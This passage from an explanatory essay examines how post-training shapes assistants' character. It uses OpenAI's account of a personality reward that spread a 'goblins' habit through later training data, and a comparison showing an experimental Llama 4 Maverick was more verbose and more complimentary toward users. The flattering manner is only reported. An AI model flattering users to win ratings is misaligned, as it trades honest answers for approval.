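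The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than those that didn't. The company gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions grew with the prompt, they grew by nearly the same proportion without it.

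OpenAI describes how a habit such as mentioning goblins can reinforce itself. A reward favors a playful style, some of the favored responses contain goblins, and the model starts mentioning goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples containing goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it discovered the cause.

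This is better evidence about post-training than the April update, because OpenAI compared responses to the same task and tracked the habit during training. A change of base model can't explain a rise within one training run, though it could explain some of the differences from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, since OpenAI doesn't say whether these models shared a base. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data at the same time, so the result can't show how much each change contributed.

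The habit is also trivial compared with a model's values, but it shows how a company can unintentionally give its assistant a recognizable quirk that other companies' assistants wouldn't share unless they trained on its output.

### Tying a difference to post-training

Researchers can attribute a difference between two assistants to post-training only if they know the assistants share a base model or they have a record of how training changed the behavior. Having both is better, because a shared base model rules out pretraining as the cause, and researchers can use the record to identify which part of post-training was responsible.

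Outsiders seldom know whether commercial models share a base, but two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may. Meta released one version publicly in April 2025, while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues took the Arena version's published responses, gave the same prompts to the public version, and compared the answers. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), more enthusiastic (0.95) and more complimentary about the user's question (0.92). If the two versions share a base, post-training changed the manner of almost every answer. Findeis and colleagues call them "related but non-identical", so a shared base is plausible but unconfirmed.

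A shared name is weaker evidence that two assistants have similar base models, because a company can change the base and keep the name, or the reverse. Consistent values and manner across versions don't clearly show the effect of post-training either. The Claude models' consistent emphasis on ethical responsibility fits Anthropic's practice of deliberately training character, but Anthropic may also have used similar pretraining data for all of them. The same uncertainty applies to the default personas of Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

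A record of character training is most useful when it includes a comparison with a model that didn't receive that training. Anthropic describes its method, but readers can't tell from a description how Claude would behave without the training. Anthropic could find out by post-training the same base model twice, once with character training and once without, and giving both versions the same requests. Maiya and colleagues made a similar comparison for open models.
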